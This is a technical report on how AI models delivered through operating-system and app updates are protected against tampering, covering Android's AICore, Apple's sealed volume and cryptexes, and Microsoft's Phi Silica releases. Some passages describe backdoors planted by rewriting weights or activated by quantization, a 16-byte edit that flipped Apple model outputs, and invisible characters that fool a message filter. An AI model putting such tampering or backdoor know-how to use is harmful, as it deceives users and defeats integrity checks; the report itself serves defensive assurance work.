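# Update integrity and tamper resistance for AI models delivered through operating-system and app updates

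## How AI models reach a device and what an update must guarantee

An on-device model is an AI model stored and run on the user's own phone or PC instead of on a company's servers. Most of it is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. On many recent Android phones, Google's Gemini Nano model summarises recordings, suggests replies to messages and flags probable scams. Suppliers replace such models much as they do other software, through operating-system or app updates, often in the background.

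An update of this kind raises two concerns. Someone may alter the model, either on its way to the device or after it arrives, or the supplier may ship a correctly signed model that performs worse than the one before. Engineers have worked on tampering for decades, mostly for ordinary programs, and their tools work fairly well for models too. There is no equivalent tool for catching a worse model, because checking a file cannot show how the model inside it will perform.

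### From the supplier's build to the first answer

A supplier trains a base model for general use and often adds adapters, small sets of extra weights that each fit the base model to one task. When the base model changes, Google prepares an evaluation set for each supported language and scores the new model with human raters, statistical measures and other language models, according to *The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025). Google then uses the scores to decide whether a feature such as summarisation needs a newly trained adapter to maintain its quality.

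The trained model is usually too large and slow for a phone, so the supplier compresses it. Quantization, the most common method, stores each weight in fewer bits, which loses some precision. For example, in *Unlocking Peak Performance on Qualcomm NPU with LiteRT*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025) cut the weights of FastVLM, a small vision model, to 8 bits each. The supplier then packages the weights with a description of the model's calculations and its input and output formats.

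The next step is compilation, which translates the model into instructions for a particular chip. Phones increasingly run models on a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for that work, and NPUs differ from one chip to the next. A developer who uses LiteRT, Google's software for running models on devices, can compile before release and produce one build per chip, or ship a single file and let each phone compile it. The second option matters for integrity because the phone then runs instructions that no supplier signed.

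The supplier signs the finished package and puts it on a server. The device downloads it, checks it and installs it. When a user first uses the feature, a runtime (the program that executes models) loads the weights into memory and assigns the calculations to the NPU, the graphics processor or the main processor. It converts the user's text or photo into numbers, runs them through the model and turns the result into an answer. A check on the downloaded file covers only one of the forms the model takes along this path. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on mobile models, that protection has to cover every form, including the copies that loading and conversion create.

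### Three delivery routes

A model can ship inside the operating-system image, the complete set of system files that a phone maker builds and signs as one unit. The model then changes only when the system changes, and it shares the system's protections, such as Apple's sealed system volume. However, including the model makes the image larger, and a fix to the model has to wait for a system release.

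Many suppliers therefore deliver the model as a separate system component. On Android, a system service called AICore stores Gemini Nano, updates it and runs it for any app that makes a request. App developers have no part in the update. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* page for developers, AICore has no direct internet access, and its model downloads pass through a companion program, Private Compute Services, whose source code is public. The page does not explain how AICore checks the file after it arrives.

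According to Google's help page *About Android AICore*, the phone keeps both the old and the new model for up to three days after an update, so that it can switch back immediately if the new one "encounters an error", without downloading gigabytes again. The page doesn't define an error. The term presumably covers crashes but may well exclude poor output, such as a summary that misses the point.

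Apps can also bring their own models. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes how a developer uploads models to the Play store in "AI packs" of up to 1.5 GB each. A pack set to install with the app arrives as an APK, Android's signed package format. Other packs go into the app's internal storage, right after installation or when the app requests them. The packs contain only models, with no program libraries, and are updated together with the app. Play can send different packs to different phones based on device model, memory or chip. The developer can also use a staged rollout, which releases an update to increasingly large groups of devices, with a check before each expansion.

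Responsibility for a model depends on how it reaches the device. The maker of the operating system is responsible for a model in a system image, and the app's developer, which may be a company of any size, is responsible for a model in an app. With a component like AICore, Google can change an app's behaviour by replacing a model, even if the app's developer has changed nothing.

### Hashes, signatures and freshness

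A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing a single bit of the file changes the result. A hash only helps if the device has a trustworthy copy of the correct value to compare it with, which a digital signature provides. The supplier computes the signature from the hash with a secret key, and the device checks it with a matching public key that it already holds.

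A valid signature shows that a file comes from the claimed supplier (authenticity) and that nobody has altered it since it was signed (integrity). It does not show that the file is the current version (freshness), because a file signed two years ago still has a valid signature today. In a rollback attack, an attacker exploits this to make a device accept an old, validly signed version with known faults. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, a widely known design for update systems, also describes the freeze attack, in which an attacker keeps presenting files the device has already received to prevent it from detecting a newer one. The page's remedies are to reject any file older than those the device has already received and to let trust expire unless the supplier renews it.

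Suppliers tend to sign a manifest, a short file that describes the update and can list its hashes and version number. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021) argues for a standard manifest that protects an update whatever channel carries it.

Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how one supplier gets all of these properties for a system image. Before installing, the device sends Apple's server the hashes of each part of the update, its unique chip number and a single-use random number. The server compares the hashes with the versions Apple currently permits. If they match, it adds the chip number and signs the result. At startup, the device verifies that Apple's signature covers both the software it is loading and its own chip number, so the approval cannot be used on another device. The random number guards against reuse of an old reply. To retire a faulty version,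 Apple stops signing it, though on a Mac this works only under the Full Security setting. The drawback is that no device can update without contacting Apple.

Strict rollback protection can leave users stuck with a faulty update. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues threats to embedded devices, describes a scheme in which the device raises its minimum version as soon as new firmware has loaded successfully. Attackers then can't roll the device back, but neither can a user whose new firmware turns out to be faulty. AICore makes the opposite trade-off by keeping two models for three days. I expect this trade-off to be harder for models than for code, because a drop in quality takes longer to notice than a failure to start.

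### Checking one block of a very large file

Hashing several gigabytes every time a model loads would slow the phone and drain its battery. A hash tree avoids this. Take a model file of 4 GiB and split it into blocks of 4 KiB:

4 GiB ÷ 4 KiB = 2³² ÷ 2¹² = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 blocks

The supplier hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains, after 20 rounds in total, and signs only that hash. To check one block without reading the rest of the file, the device hashes the block, joins the result to the neighbouring hash, hashes the pair and repeats the step up to the root. It needs one neighbouring hash per level, which makes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. If the final value equals the signed root, the block is genuine.

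Real systems use flatter trees. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes the usual set-up, in which each 4 KiB block holds 128 hashes. The same file then needs three levels of hash blocks (8,192, then 64, then one). The tree takes up about 34 MB, under one per cent of the file's size.

Android applies the idea to entire system partitions with a kernel feature, dm-verity. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Implement dm-verity*, the kernel checks each block as it is read from storage and returns a read error if the check fails, as if the disk were damaged. This suits models inside a system image. A model that updates separately must be on writable storage, where dm-verity cannot work. For such files there is fs-verity, which makes an individual file read-only and checks every read against that file's own hash tree.

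On its own, though, fs-verity detects only accidental damage. An attacker who can replace the whole file can also build a matching hash tree, so a trusted program still has to compare the root hash with a value the supplier signed. A check at download or installation does not detect later changes to the file, whereas a load-time check verifies the model each time the device loads it to run. dm-verity has an optional setting that reduces overhead by checking each data block only once, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, this setting misses tampering that occurs while the device is running.

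### Four attackers

How much these checks achieve depends on what the attacker controls.

An attacker with access to the supplier's build system or signing key can produce a malicious model that passes every check on the device. The supplier has to stop this before release by requiring several keys to approve an update, keeping some of them offline, and having someone outside the build team confirm what went into the build. After release, the supplier can only revoke the key and ship a replacement. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) found that update systems at the time had weak or no defences against a stolen key. The problem remains wherever a single key is enough to approve an update.

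An attacker who controls only the download path, such as through a hostile Wi-Fi network or a compromised download server, can do much less. The signature check after download catches an altered file, and version and expiry checks catch an old one. Apple can let a Mac store updates for nearby iPhones because the signature check does not depend on where the file came from. The attacker can still block updates altogether, which a well-designed device can detect but not fix.

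The operating system separates apps from one another, so a program without administrative rights normally cannot change a model stored in a read-only system partition or in another app's internal storage. AICore also accepts connections from only a short list of system packages. If a flaw in the system or a carelessly written app leaves the model file writable, only a check at load time can still detect the change.

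An attacker with root access, meaning full administrative control of the running system, is hard to defend against because they can replace both the model and the program that checks it. On Linux, the root user can even add certificates to the list that fs-verity's built-in signature check relies on. A chain of checks at startup, beginning from a key that the manufacturer burns into the chip, can still detect changes to the protected system partitions, but it reveals little about a model on writable storage. To verify such a model, an outside party needs attestation, which is evidence of what software a machine is running, signed with a key held in hardware. That evidence has to cover the model as well as the system.

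The person with root access may be the phone's owner. Huang and colleagues consider attacks on the model file comparatively practical because anyone can install the app on their own device and take it apart. But altering one's own copy does not directly harm anyone else. To reach other users, an attacker must distribute the altered app or break into their devices, and a result from a researcher's own phone should not count as proof that the attacker can do either.

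Published defences also lean towards the supplier's interest in keeping a model secret, which does not help users check that they have the right model. In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that half of the defences address model theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

### Why model updates are harder to assure than code updates

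Models change fairly often. Gemini Nano version 2 ran on the Pixel 9 Pro, and version 3 launched with the Pixel 10 in August 2025. 9to5Google (2026) reported in April that version 4 would come to new flagship phones later that year. Each replacement can be gigabytes in size, but size is the easiest part of the problem because hash trees handle it.

Model weights are harder to inspect than source code. A reviewer can compare two versions of a program's source code line by line and ask what each change is for, but comparing two sets of weights yields a long list of changed numbers with no indication of what any of them does. Ordinary testing can also miss a malicious change. Huang and colleagues describe TYPHON, an attack that rewrites selected weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off, while the model works normally on all other inputs.

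The number of builds also makes testing harder. *LiteRT* (Wang, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) refers to "hundreds of NPU SoC variants", meaning different phone chips with an NPU, and a tester with one phone sees only one build. Compression can also change more than precision. Huang and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues on a backdoor that stays dormant in the full-precision model and becomes active once quantization rounds the weights to 8 bits. A clean test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed file that users receive, and an assessor would want to test the shipped builds.

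Finally, a genuine file may behave worse than the one it replaces. A new model can score higher on average and still produce negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Google's evaluation sets and adapters address this risk, but outsiders have little information to judge by. The post by Chang and colleagues reports that processing speed on a Pixel 10 Pro rose from 610 to 940 tokens (word fragments) per second between versions 2 and 3, but it gives no quality scores for either version.

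### Deployment and operational assurance

Third-party assurance is checking and reporting by someone other than the supplier. Deployment assurance covers an update before and during release. An assessor would test the builds for the main chips against the versions they replace, confirm that the released files have the same hashes as the tested ones, and review the results at each stage of the rollout. This needs the supplier's cooperation, although a transparency log, a public and append-only record of releases, could let others confirm the hashes themselves.

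Operational assurance covers which version of an update devices are running, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it still performs as it did in testing. The closest published scheme is probably Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, which pairs provenance (evidence of where a model came from and how its supplier built it) with attestation of the machine that runs it. It requires both because either the model or the machine can be compromised when the other is sound. Under the scheme, approval also expires without fresh evidence. The scheme is for organisations that run their own equipment, and it establishes what is running but not how well it performs.

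A model's performance in use is harder to observe on a phone than on a server. AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs, which protects the user but also leaves no data for measuring a decline. An assessor would have to rely on volunteers, test devices or reports that users choose to send. A complaint about a bad answer would also need to identify the model version that produced it, because the phone holds two versions for up to three days after an update.

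## Apple's system models: what the seal checks and what it leaves unchecked

Apple ships hundreds of small AI models inside its operating systems. They filter text messages, predict how a battery will charge and rank widgets to suggest. Apple's Core ML software loads and runs them on the device. The company also ships larger language models for Apple Intelligence, its set of writing, summarising and image features.

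Apple protects these models with defences it built for the whole operating system. It approves each system update separately for each device and seals the installed files with a hash tree. A preprint from November 2026 reports that once the seal no longer applies, nothing else stops an altered model from loading. This is probably right, but an attacker needs deep control of the device to get around the seal.

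### How Apple authorises an update

When a device asks Apple for permission to update, it sends its processor's unique number, called the Exclusive Chip Identification (ECID), and a single-use random number, called a nonce. These numbers limit where and when Apple's signed reply is valid.

Suppose an attacker wants to put an old version of iOS with a known flaw on someone's phone. Copying the old system and its signed approval from another phone fails, because the approval contains the other phone's ECID. Reusing an approval saved from the victim's own phone should fail too, because it contains an old nonce. The attacker could also request a new approval, but the server rejects the request if Apple has stopped signing that version.

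Apple's *cryptex-image4* (2020), a manual page for the modified iPhones that Apple supplies to security researchers, explains that the chip combines the nonce with its own private key. An attacker who knows a phone's identifying numbers therefore still needs the phone itself to obtain a valid approval. The page also lists a bug. The nonce for add-on software on these phones was supposed to change after every system update but did not, so an approval from before the update could have remained valid afterwards. The bug illustrates that protection against replay fails if the device doesn't change the nonce when it should. However, the page is six years old and covers only research phones, so it is weak evidence about current products.

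Apple approves a system version as a whole, including any models inside it, so an owner cannot install the security fixes and keep an older built-in model. Each approval is a private exchange between one device and Apple, whereas Apple opens every release of its Private Cloud Compute servers to outside inspection.

### The sealed system volume

After installation, a different mechanism checks the operating system's files. Since macOS 11 and iOS 15, these files have been on a read-only volume with a hash tree over its entire contents. Apple calls the root hash the seal. During an update, the device computes the seal from the files on its own storage and compares it with the value Apple signed. It repeats the comparison at every startup. If the values differ, a Mac stops and prompts the user to reinstall macOS, and an iPhone prompts the user to update the system.

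The startup check confirms the root of the tree, and the remaining checks happen as the device runs. According to Apple's *Signed system volume security*, the system hashes data as it reads it from storage and compares the result with the expected hash. If the hashes don't match, the requesting software doesn't receive the data. Apple states that this applies to "code and noncode", which matters because a model file is data. The Eclectic Light Company's *APFS* (2024), from a website about the inner workings of Macs, gives the same account and notes that checking on each read avoids a long check of the whole volume. However, it cites Apple's security guide, so it isn't an independent test.

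The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives programs a second layer of protection by enforcing a code signature when it loads them to run. Weights do not run as code, so this check does not apply to them. If an attacker disables only the seal, the signature check can still catch an altered program but not an altered model.

iPhone and iPad owners cannot turn off the seal, but Mac owners can if they first choose a lower security mode and turn off FileVault, Apple's disk encryption. Turning off the seal removes the main protection for the models in the Mac's system volume.

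### Cryptexes and the language models

Apple delivers its language models for the Mac in a different container, the cryptex. A cryptex is a sealed disk image, a single file that holds a complete file system with its own hash tree. macOS checks a cryptex against its signed root hash before it finishes attaching the contents to the rest of the system.

According to Apple's platform security guide (2026), Apple moved the parts of the system that need frequent fixes, such as Safari and some system libraries, into cryptexes so that it can patch them without resealing the whole system volume. The hashes of these cryptexes are in a separate signed ticket, which is also bound to one device.

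Such patches are easy to undo. Researchers at Calif took one apart and found a 15 MB patch for the system cryptex, along with reverse patches for restoring the original. Both users and Apple can remove the patches. A device can also suggest removal if an app that Apple has flagged crashes much more often after the patch. This arrangement would work well for models too, but a trigger based on crashes would miss a drop in quality, as with AICore's switch back to an old model.

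The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* examined the system log of a Mac running macOS 15.5 with Apple Intelligence turned on. Soon after startup, the Mac attached 23 AI-related cryptexes totalling 7.2 GB. One held security certificates, and the other 22 were for AI features. Their names suggest a base language model with 3 billion parameters, a smaller one with 300 million, an image generator and separate components for tasks such as proofreading and summarising.

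For each cryptex, the log shows macOS validating the signed manifest and then the root hash on storage before completing the attachment. The log marks the root-hash check as required, so an altered image should fail to attach, although the published log lines contain only successes. These lines do not show whether Apple binds the approval of an AI cryptex to one device, as it does for the system cryptexes.

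The timing gives a clue to how much the Mac checks at this point. It processed all 23 cryptexes in 0.78 seconds:

7.2 GB ÷ 0.78 s ≈ 9.2 GB per second

That is probably too fast for the Mac to have read and hashed every byte. More likely, it verified the root hashes first and checks each block only when something reads it, as it does for the system volume. This later check matters because the disk images are on the Mac's writable data volume, where an attacker with root access could otherwise wait until a cryptex was attached and then alter its contents.

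By macOS 26.2, the total had risen to 28, again including one certificate store, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Which cryptexes does macOS Tahoe load?*. Apple had added ten, including components for suggesting items in Reminders and drafting replies in Messages. It had removed five, including one with "language safety guardrail" in its name. An outsider can see that an update changed the set of components, which is more than many suppliers allow, but can't tell from the list whether Apple dropped that safeguard, renamed it or built it into another model.

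### What the Core ML study collected

Researchers have studied the small models more closely. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML artifacts (model packages and loose model files) from six system images and two devices. Of these, 463 came from a test device running iOS 26.1, 501 from iPhone and iPad system images, and most of the rest from Apple TV. The study covered no software for Apple Watch or Vision Pro.

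The total includes duplicates, so there are fewer distinct models. For example, the Indian-English version of the text-message filter appears three times, with matching checksums. These matches are useful for assurance because they show that an outsider can confirm that two products contain the same model.

Apple's models reach a device by at least three routes. Many are part of the system volume. Others are downloaded separately through MobileAsset, Apple's service for extra system content. The large AI models come in cryptexes, which MobileAsset also attaches on a Mac. A single feature can depend on more than one delivery. The Brazilian-Portuguese message filter at first failed to load on the test device because MobileAsset had not yet delivered a component that turns text into numbers, but it worked in a later session, after the download. Recording the filter's own version would therefore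 not be enough to establish what was running.

Of the 1,137 artifacts, 368 (about a third) had learned parameters that anyone with the file could read. The true number may be higher, because the scan sampled only 64 KiB of each. Agyemang and colleagues found no encryption that their software recognised.

Readable weights are a secrecy problem for Apple and make it easier for an attacker to choose what to change, but they do not by themselves let anyone change a model on another person's phone. They also help outside assessors, who can unpack two system images and see which models differ. This study's images came from public download sites, so an assessor could make this comparison before installing an update.

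The study also found an internal build token, unique to each build, in all 166 packages that use Core ML's newer program format. The study treats the tokens as a leak because they can expose unannounced models, but an assessor could use them to identify which build a device holds. A token does not prove that a model is intact, because an attacker can alter the weights and leave the token in place.

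### The 16-byte experiment

Agyemang and colleagues also altered models directly in a virtual iPhone, a simulated phone running on a computer. They had jailbroken it, removing Apple's restrictions on changing the system, and had root access.

The first model helps decide whether the phone presents suggestions by grouping related events or by showing the most recent one. After a 16-byte change to its weights, the model switched from grouping to recency with complete confidence on 7 of 8 test inputs, and the eighth became a tie. The second model predicts whether the user will engage with a widget. A 64-byte change switched its prediction from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged" on every test input.

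Core ML loaded both altered models and ran them normally. The researchers found no checksum, signature or other check on an individual model's weights in the code they inspected. They also altered some files that describe how the two models can be retrained, but this had no effect because Core ML doesn't read those files when it produces an answer.

The 16 changed bytes make up one thirteenth of the first model's weight file, which is only 208 bytes long. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how many bytes it would take to steer a language model with billions of weights.

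The experiment measured the answers that Core ML returned. Both models feed suggestion features, so it is reasonable to expect an altered answer to change a suggestion on the screen, but the experiment did not observe a system service acting on one.

### What the attacker needs

The edits in the experiment were possible only because the jailbreak had altered the chain of checks that Apple runs when an iPhone starts up. Controlling that chain takes much more than the ability to run a malicious app. The study also distinguishes it from root access on a stock iPhone, where Apple's startup checks are intact. With root access on a stock phone, an attacker can read every model and write to unsealed parts of storage, but cannot rewrite a model in the sealed volume.

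The changes also lasted only until the test device rebooted, when its original models and answers returned. An attacker using this method would have to repeat it after every restart.

Agyemang and colleagues argue that an attacker who controls the startup chain could make the edits permanent "with the seal intact". They infer this from the missing per-file check and did not demonstrate it. The argument is plausible, but an intact seal gives little assurance when the attacker controls the program that checks it. Such an attacker could also replace ordinary programs, spy on the owner or disable security features, all of which seem more useful than changing a widget suggestion.

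The virtual phone raises another doubt about what "no check observed" can prove. The developer Lakr233 explains in *vphone-cli* that the tool behind the test device modifies the startup chain before the virtual iPhone runs, so some of Apple's protections may already have been off. The paper attributes the missing check to the platform. This is probably right for Core ML, since a jailbreak has no obvious reason to remove a check on model files. Repeating the test on physical hardware and listing each disabled protection would make the case stronger.

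The study did not cover attacks on Apple's delivery channel. Nothing in it suggests that an attacker could send altered models to other people's phones through a software update. To do that, an attacker would have to get past the authorisation server or steal Apple's signing keys.

The result also does not transfer to Apple's language models. Both edited models were in the system volume, whereas the language models are in cryptexes, each with its own signed root hash. Agyemang and colleagues did not try to alter a cryptex, so their experiment does not show whether someone could change Apple Intelligence by editing 16 bytes.

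### Where Apple's account and the study differ

Agyemang and colleagues report "zero runtime integrity verification" of model weights. Apple describes a check on every read from the system volume while the device is running. The two claims mostly concern different software and different conditions, so they conflict less than they appear to.

Apple's check is in the file system, which supplies data to Core ML and everything else, and it works while the seal is in force. The study looked for a check in Core ML itself, and it tested altered files after the jailbreak had suspended the seal. The file system passed the altered data to Core ML, which did not check it, and this result is consistent with Apple's account.

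The study describes the seal as authenticating system files "in aggregate", with no check on any individual file. Apple, however, says the hash tree covers every byte of file data, so a single altered block in a model should fail when the device reads it. If Apple is right, a stock iPhone already has something close to a load-time check for these models, because loading a model means reading its file. The protection would not extend to a copy already in memory, which the system may reuse without rereading storage.

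The experiment cannot settle this point. A proper test would change a model's bytes on the storage of a device with a working seal, bypassing the file system, and then check whether the model still loads. For now, the main evidence for the read-time check on a stock iPhone is Apple's description. It is specific and fits the design of similar systems such as Android's dm-verity, so it deserves a fair amount of trust, though less than a published test would.

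The reboot result is also slightly puzzling. Apple's account implies that a device with a broken seal should stop at startup and ask for an update, yet the test device started with its original models, and their SHA-256 hashes matched those taken before the edits. The edits may never have reached the snapshot, the frozen copy of the system volume from which the device starts, or the modified startup chain could have behaved differently from Apple's.

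### What the authors reported to Apple

Agyemang and colleagues filed three reports with Apple's security bounty programme, which pays researchers for finding vulnerabilities. None of them concerned altered weights.

The most serious report described a crash in any program that loads Apple's hand-gesture recognition model through Core ML's public interface. The crash occurred in all four attempts on a stock iPad Pro, and also on macOS 27.0. The likely cause is an Apple library reading past the end of the model's weight file. The other two reports concerned the internal build tokens and an internal storage address that Apple had left in a model's description.

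Apple reproduced the crash and replied that "it only crashes your own application process". It declined all three reports, saying that the issues did not cross a security boundary, meaning that they gave an attacker no new access. The researchers agree. They could not make Apple's own media-analysis service crash the same way, even in a run of nearly 14 hours.

They chose not to report the missing check on weights because exploiting it requires root access. They also did not report the message filter's poor performance on phishing, which they regard as an accuracy issue. Apple's refusals therefore did not cover whether Core ML should check each model file.

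Leaving the weights out of a bounty report was reasonable, because the attacker must already control the device. But an assurance assessor wants to know which model produced an answer, and a missing check makes that harder to establish, whether or not it counts as a vulnerability.

### Would a check on each file help?

The study mainly proposes checking the hash of each model file at load time. It states that this check would have caught every harmful edit in its experiment with little overhead. The check would have caught the edits, since each one changed the file's hash, but it is less clear that it would have stopped the attacker.

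An attacker who controls the startup chain may be able to change both the expected hash stored on the device and the program that checks it. The check would need signed hashes and a checking program that the attacker cannot alter even with control of the kernel. Apple describes such a component for code on its recent chips, the Trusted Execution Monitor, which enforces rules about what may run even when an attacker can write to the kernel's memory. Extending it to model weights might be feasible, but it would take more work than adding a hash to Core ML and would help little if the attacker had already replaced the device's startup chain.

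A simple load-time check would do more against weaker attackers. It could detect an altered model in the system volume of a Mac with the seal turned off. It could also protect any model that MobileAsset stores as an ordinary file outside a cryptex. Root access on a stock device may be enough to change such a file, and the study did not test whether Apple already verifies these files at each load. Testing this seems the most useful next experiment, because the attacker would not need a jailbreak.

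The check should take little time for most of these models. Assuming a phone can hash 1 GB per second, a rate not taken from the study, checking the 1.42 MiB (about 1.5 million bytes) Indian-English message filter would take about 1.5 milliseconds. The first loads of the three message filters timed in the study took between 21 and 384 milliseconds. Hashing the full 7.2 GB of AI cryptexes at the same rate would take about seven seconds, so the hash tree remains the better tool for those.

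Some models are also meant to change. Eleven of the artifacts, which are copies of three models, have a setting that allows retraining on the device. A retrained model would fail a comparison with Apple's original hash even if nobody had tampered with it. To detect tampering after retraining, the device would have to sign each retrained version with a key that an attacker with root access could not use.

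The check would also have to cover more than the weights. The US-English message filter comes with a settings file that requires a score of 0.85 before the filter treats a message as promotional. Changing that number would change the filter's results without changing the model's hash. The same applies to parts that arrive separately, such as the component missing from the Brazilian-Portuguese filter.

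A hash check doesn't protect against faults in a genuine model. The hand-gesture model that causes the crash is Apple's own file and would pass. So would the message filters, which labelled 8 or 9 out of 10 phishing messages as ordinary transactions without any tampering. Inserting invisible characters into messages changed the Indian-English filter's label on 13 out of 20. These samples are small, and the results cover only the filter's labels, not where the messages ended up in the inbox. But a scammer can send a text message without any access to the phone, so altering the message is a more practical way to defeat the filter than editing its weights.

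Per-file hashes would be most useful to an outside assessor if Apple published them. An assessor can already calculate them for models in a public system image and, on a Mac, compare them with the installed files, since researchers have read models directly from a Mac's system library. Checking someone else's iPhone is harder because the assessor would have to rely on the phone to report its own hashes, and a compromised phone could report the correct values while running an altered model. Attestation that covered the model files would make such a report much harder to fake.

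## Phi Silica and Apple's language model: genuine updates that change behaviour

Attestation could show which model a device is running, but not whether that model makes mistakes that the previous version didn't. This matters for the language models that Microsoft and Apple build into their operating systems because, as with AICore, one update changes the model for many apps at once.

Microsoft's model, Phi Silica, summarises, rewrites and generates text on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows machines with a fast NPU. Microsoft updated it in at least six of the first eight months of 2026 and said almost nothing about what changed. Apple changes its model through system updates and does not let apps stay on the old version. The files are genuine in both cases, but developers are largely responsible for finding out whether an update has made their apps worse.

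### Phi Silica's releases in 2026

The first Phi Silica package in Microsoft's *AI components release information* dates from 25 April 2025. By 12 August 2026 the list had 62 entries for the model, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*. That works out at about four packages a month:

62 packages ÷ 15.6 months ≈ 4 per month

Most of these are parallel builds of the same release. Microsoft makes separate packages for PCs with Qualcomm, Intel and AMD processors. Windows 11 versions 24H2 and 25H2 share packages, while the newer 26H1 has its own. The table shows a selection from 2026.

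| Month | Windows 11 24H2 and 25H2 | Windows 11 26H1 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Intel: 1.2511.1326.0; Qualcomm: 1.2601.1268.0 | No package yet |
| February | AMD: 1.2602.1451.0 | Qualcomm and AMD: 1.2511.1196.0; then all three: 1.2601.1273.0 |
| April | Intel: 1.2604.515.0 | Qualcomm and Intel: 1.2603.373.0 |
| May | Qualcomm: 1.2605.856.0 | Intel and AMD: 1.2604.515.0 |
| August | Intel: 1.2608.951.0 | AMD and Qualcomm ("J32"): 1.2607.840.0 |

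The second part of each version number appears to be the year and month of the build, so 2511 would mean November 2025. If so, the January update that Microsoft (2026) released for Intel PCs was a November build, while Microsoft's *KB5077534* (2026) covers a January build for Qualcomm PCs on the same versions of Windows. Two PCs with identical Windows settings could therefore have had different models that month because one had an Intel processor and the other a Qualcomm processor.

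The newest Windows line also tended to have the older model. In May, Microsoft's *KB5096568* (2026) brought version 1.2605.856.0 to Qualcomm PCs on 24H2 and 25H2, but Microsoft's *KB5096570* (2026) still gave AMD PCs on 26H1 version 1.2604.515.0. Those AMD PCs received 1.2605.856.0 in June, and Microsoft (2026) did not replace that package until August. The latest version of Phi Silica therefore depends on the processor and the version of Windows.

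### How many builds a tester faces

Three processor makers and two Windows lines give six builds per release. Some PCs are always behind, because their owners have postponed updates or left them switched off. If three releases are still in use, the count triples:

3 processor makers × 2 Windows lines × 3 releases = 18 builds

A test of 100 prompts would then need 1,800 answers, and someone would have to mark them.

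The real number of builds per release could be higher. In August, Microsoft's *KB5124890* (2026) updated a package called Phi Silica J32 for Qualcomm PCs on 26H1, without explaining the name. If Microsoft still maintains the ordinary Qualcomm package for 26H1, each release has seven builds. Phi Silica also runs on the graphics processor in some PCs without a fast NPU.

The eighteen builds may not all behave differently, though. According to Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note*, the NPU and graphics-processor versions use the same weights and produce answers of the same quality. If that is right, a tester could run the full set of prompts on one build and a short set on the others. The note also states that only the NPU version can compress long prompts. Compression could lose details, so the short set should include some long documents.

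### What the release notes disclose

Microsoft publishes a support article for each package, listing the version, the processor, the Windows versions and the package being replaced. The articles describe the content of the change with one of two stock phrases, either "is a new release" or "includes improvements".

The choice between "new release" and "improvements" seems to carry no information. Microsoft's *KB5090934* (2026) describes version 1.2604.515.0 as a new release for Intel PCs on 24H2 and 25H2, but Microsoft described the same version number as improvements for AMD PCs on 26H1. Month after month, the articles for 24H2 and 25H2 describe Qualcomm packages as improvements and Intel and AMD packages as new releases. The wording probably comes from a template for each kind of package.

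None of these articles states whether Microsoft retrained the model, changed its safety filter, fixed a crash or only made it faster. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Component updates* (2026) similarly reported that Microsoft's AI components in general receive updates every few weeks, with no visible changes and no detailed breakdown. Some of the updates may well have left Phi Silica's answers unchanged, but an outsider would have to test each one to find out.

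Users can at least check which version is installed, because Windows lists each package by name and number in its update history. A developer who receives a complaint can ask the user for that number. The number identifies the package Windows installed but, like Apple's build tokens, does not prove that the files are still intact.

### Removing or delaying an update

Windows Update downloads and installs each package automatically. Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026), which covers the August package for Intel PCs, describes no way to remove it, delay it or return to the previous version. The package requires the latest cumulative update, the regular bundle of Windows fixes. Postponing that bundle would probably delay the model too, but it would also leave the PC without security fixes, so it is a poor choice for most people.

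On PCs without a fast NPU, Windows downloads Phi Silica on demand and the user can delete it in Settings. On Copilot+ PCs, the system manages the model. Notebookcheck found that owners of Copilot+ PCs could remove only the image generator out of the nine AI components on Microsoft's list. They have been able to do so only since 28 July 2026.

Windows may start letting users uninstall Phi Silica. Kundu's *Windows 11 may soon let you uninstall the AI models* describes a hidden settings page in a test build of Windows with an option to remove the model. Microsoft had not announced the page, and the researchers who found it had to switch it on by hand. It also listed each model's publisher, version, size and installation date, which would help users work out when an app's behaviour changed.

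Uninstalling a model is still much less useful to a developer than rolling back to the previous version. If an app worked well with the July model but works poorly with the August one, deleting the August model leaves it without a model. Microsoft's transparency note advises developers to build in a switch that quickly turns off Phi Silica features if a safety problem appears. That switch is a developer's main emergency measure on a Copilot+ PC, since only Microsoft can replace the model.

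### The move to Aion Instruct

The next update is a much bigger change than a monthly package. Al-Joundi (2026) announced in *Microsoft Aion Instruct* on 13 November that Microsoft will replace Phi Silica with a different model, Aion Instruct. The new model has 2.3 billion parameters, down from 3.8 billion in Phi Silica, and accepts prompts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 3,500. Members of the Windows Insider Program, who test early versions of Windows, are due to receive it in late November. Microsoft is aiming for a general release in late January 2027.

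Microsoft expects most developers to need no changes. However, Al-Joundi lists several groups that will have to act:

- Apps with highly customised prompts, such as their own system prompts, need revision.
- So do apps that bring their own adapters.
- Apps that extract information from the model's text with their own code may break, because Aion Instruct adds an invisible watermark to its output.
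- Apps that depend on Phi Silica's particular behaviour or wording need a fresh quality check.

This discloses much more than the monthly notes. Developers have about ten weeks between the announcement and the planned general release, and can test on Insider machines for around two months of that time. The groups on the list probably consist of the apps whose developers put the most work into Phi Silica, so those developers will face the disruption.

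Microsoft added the watermark to meet legal requirements in some regions for marking AI-generated text. A model that exactly reproduced the old behaviour would lack the watermark, so Microsoft had to make at least this part of the change, even for developers who would prefer no change.

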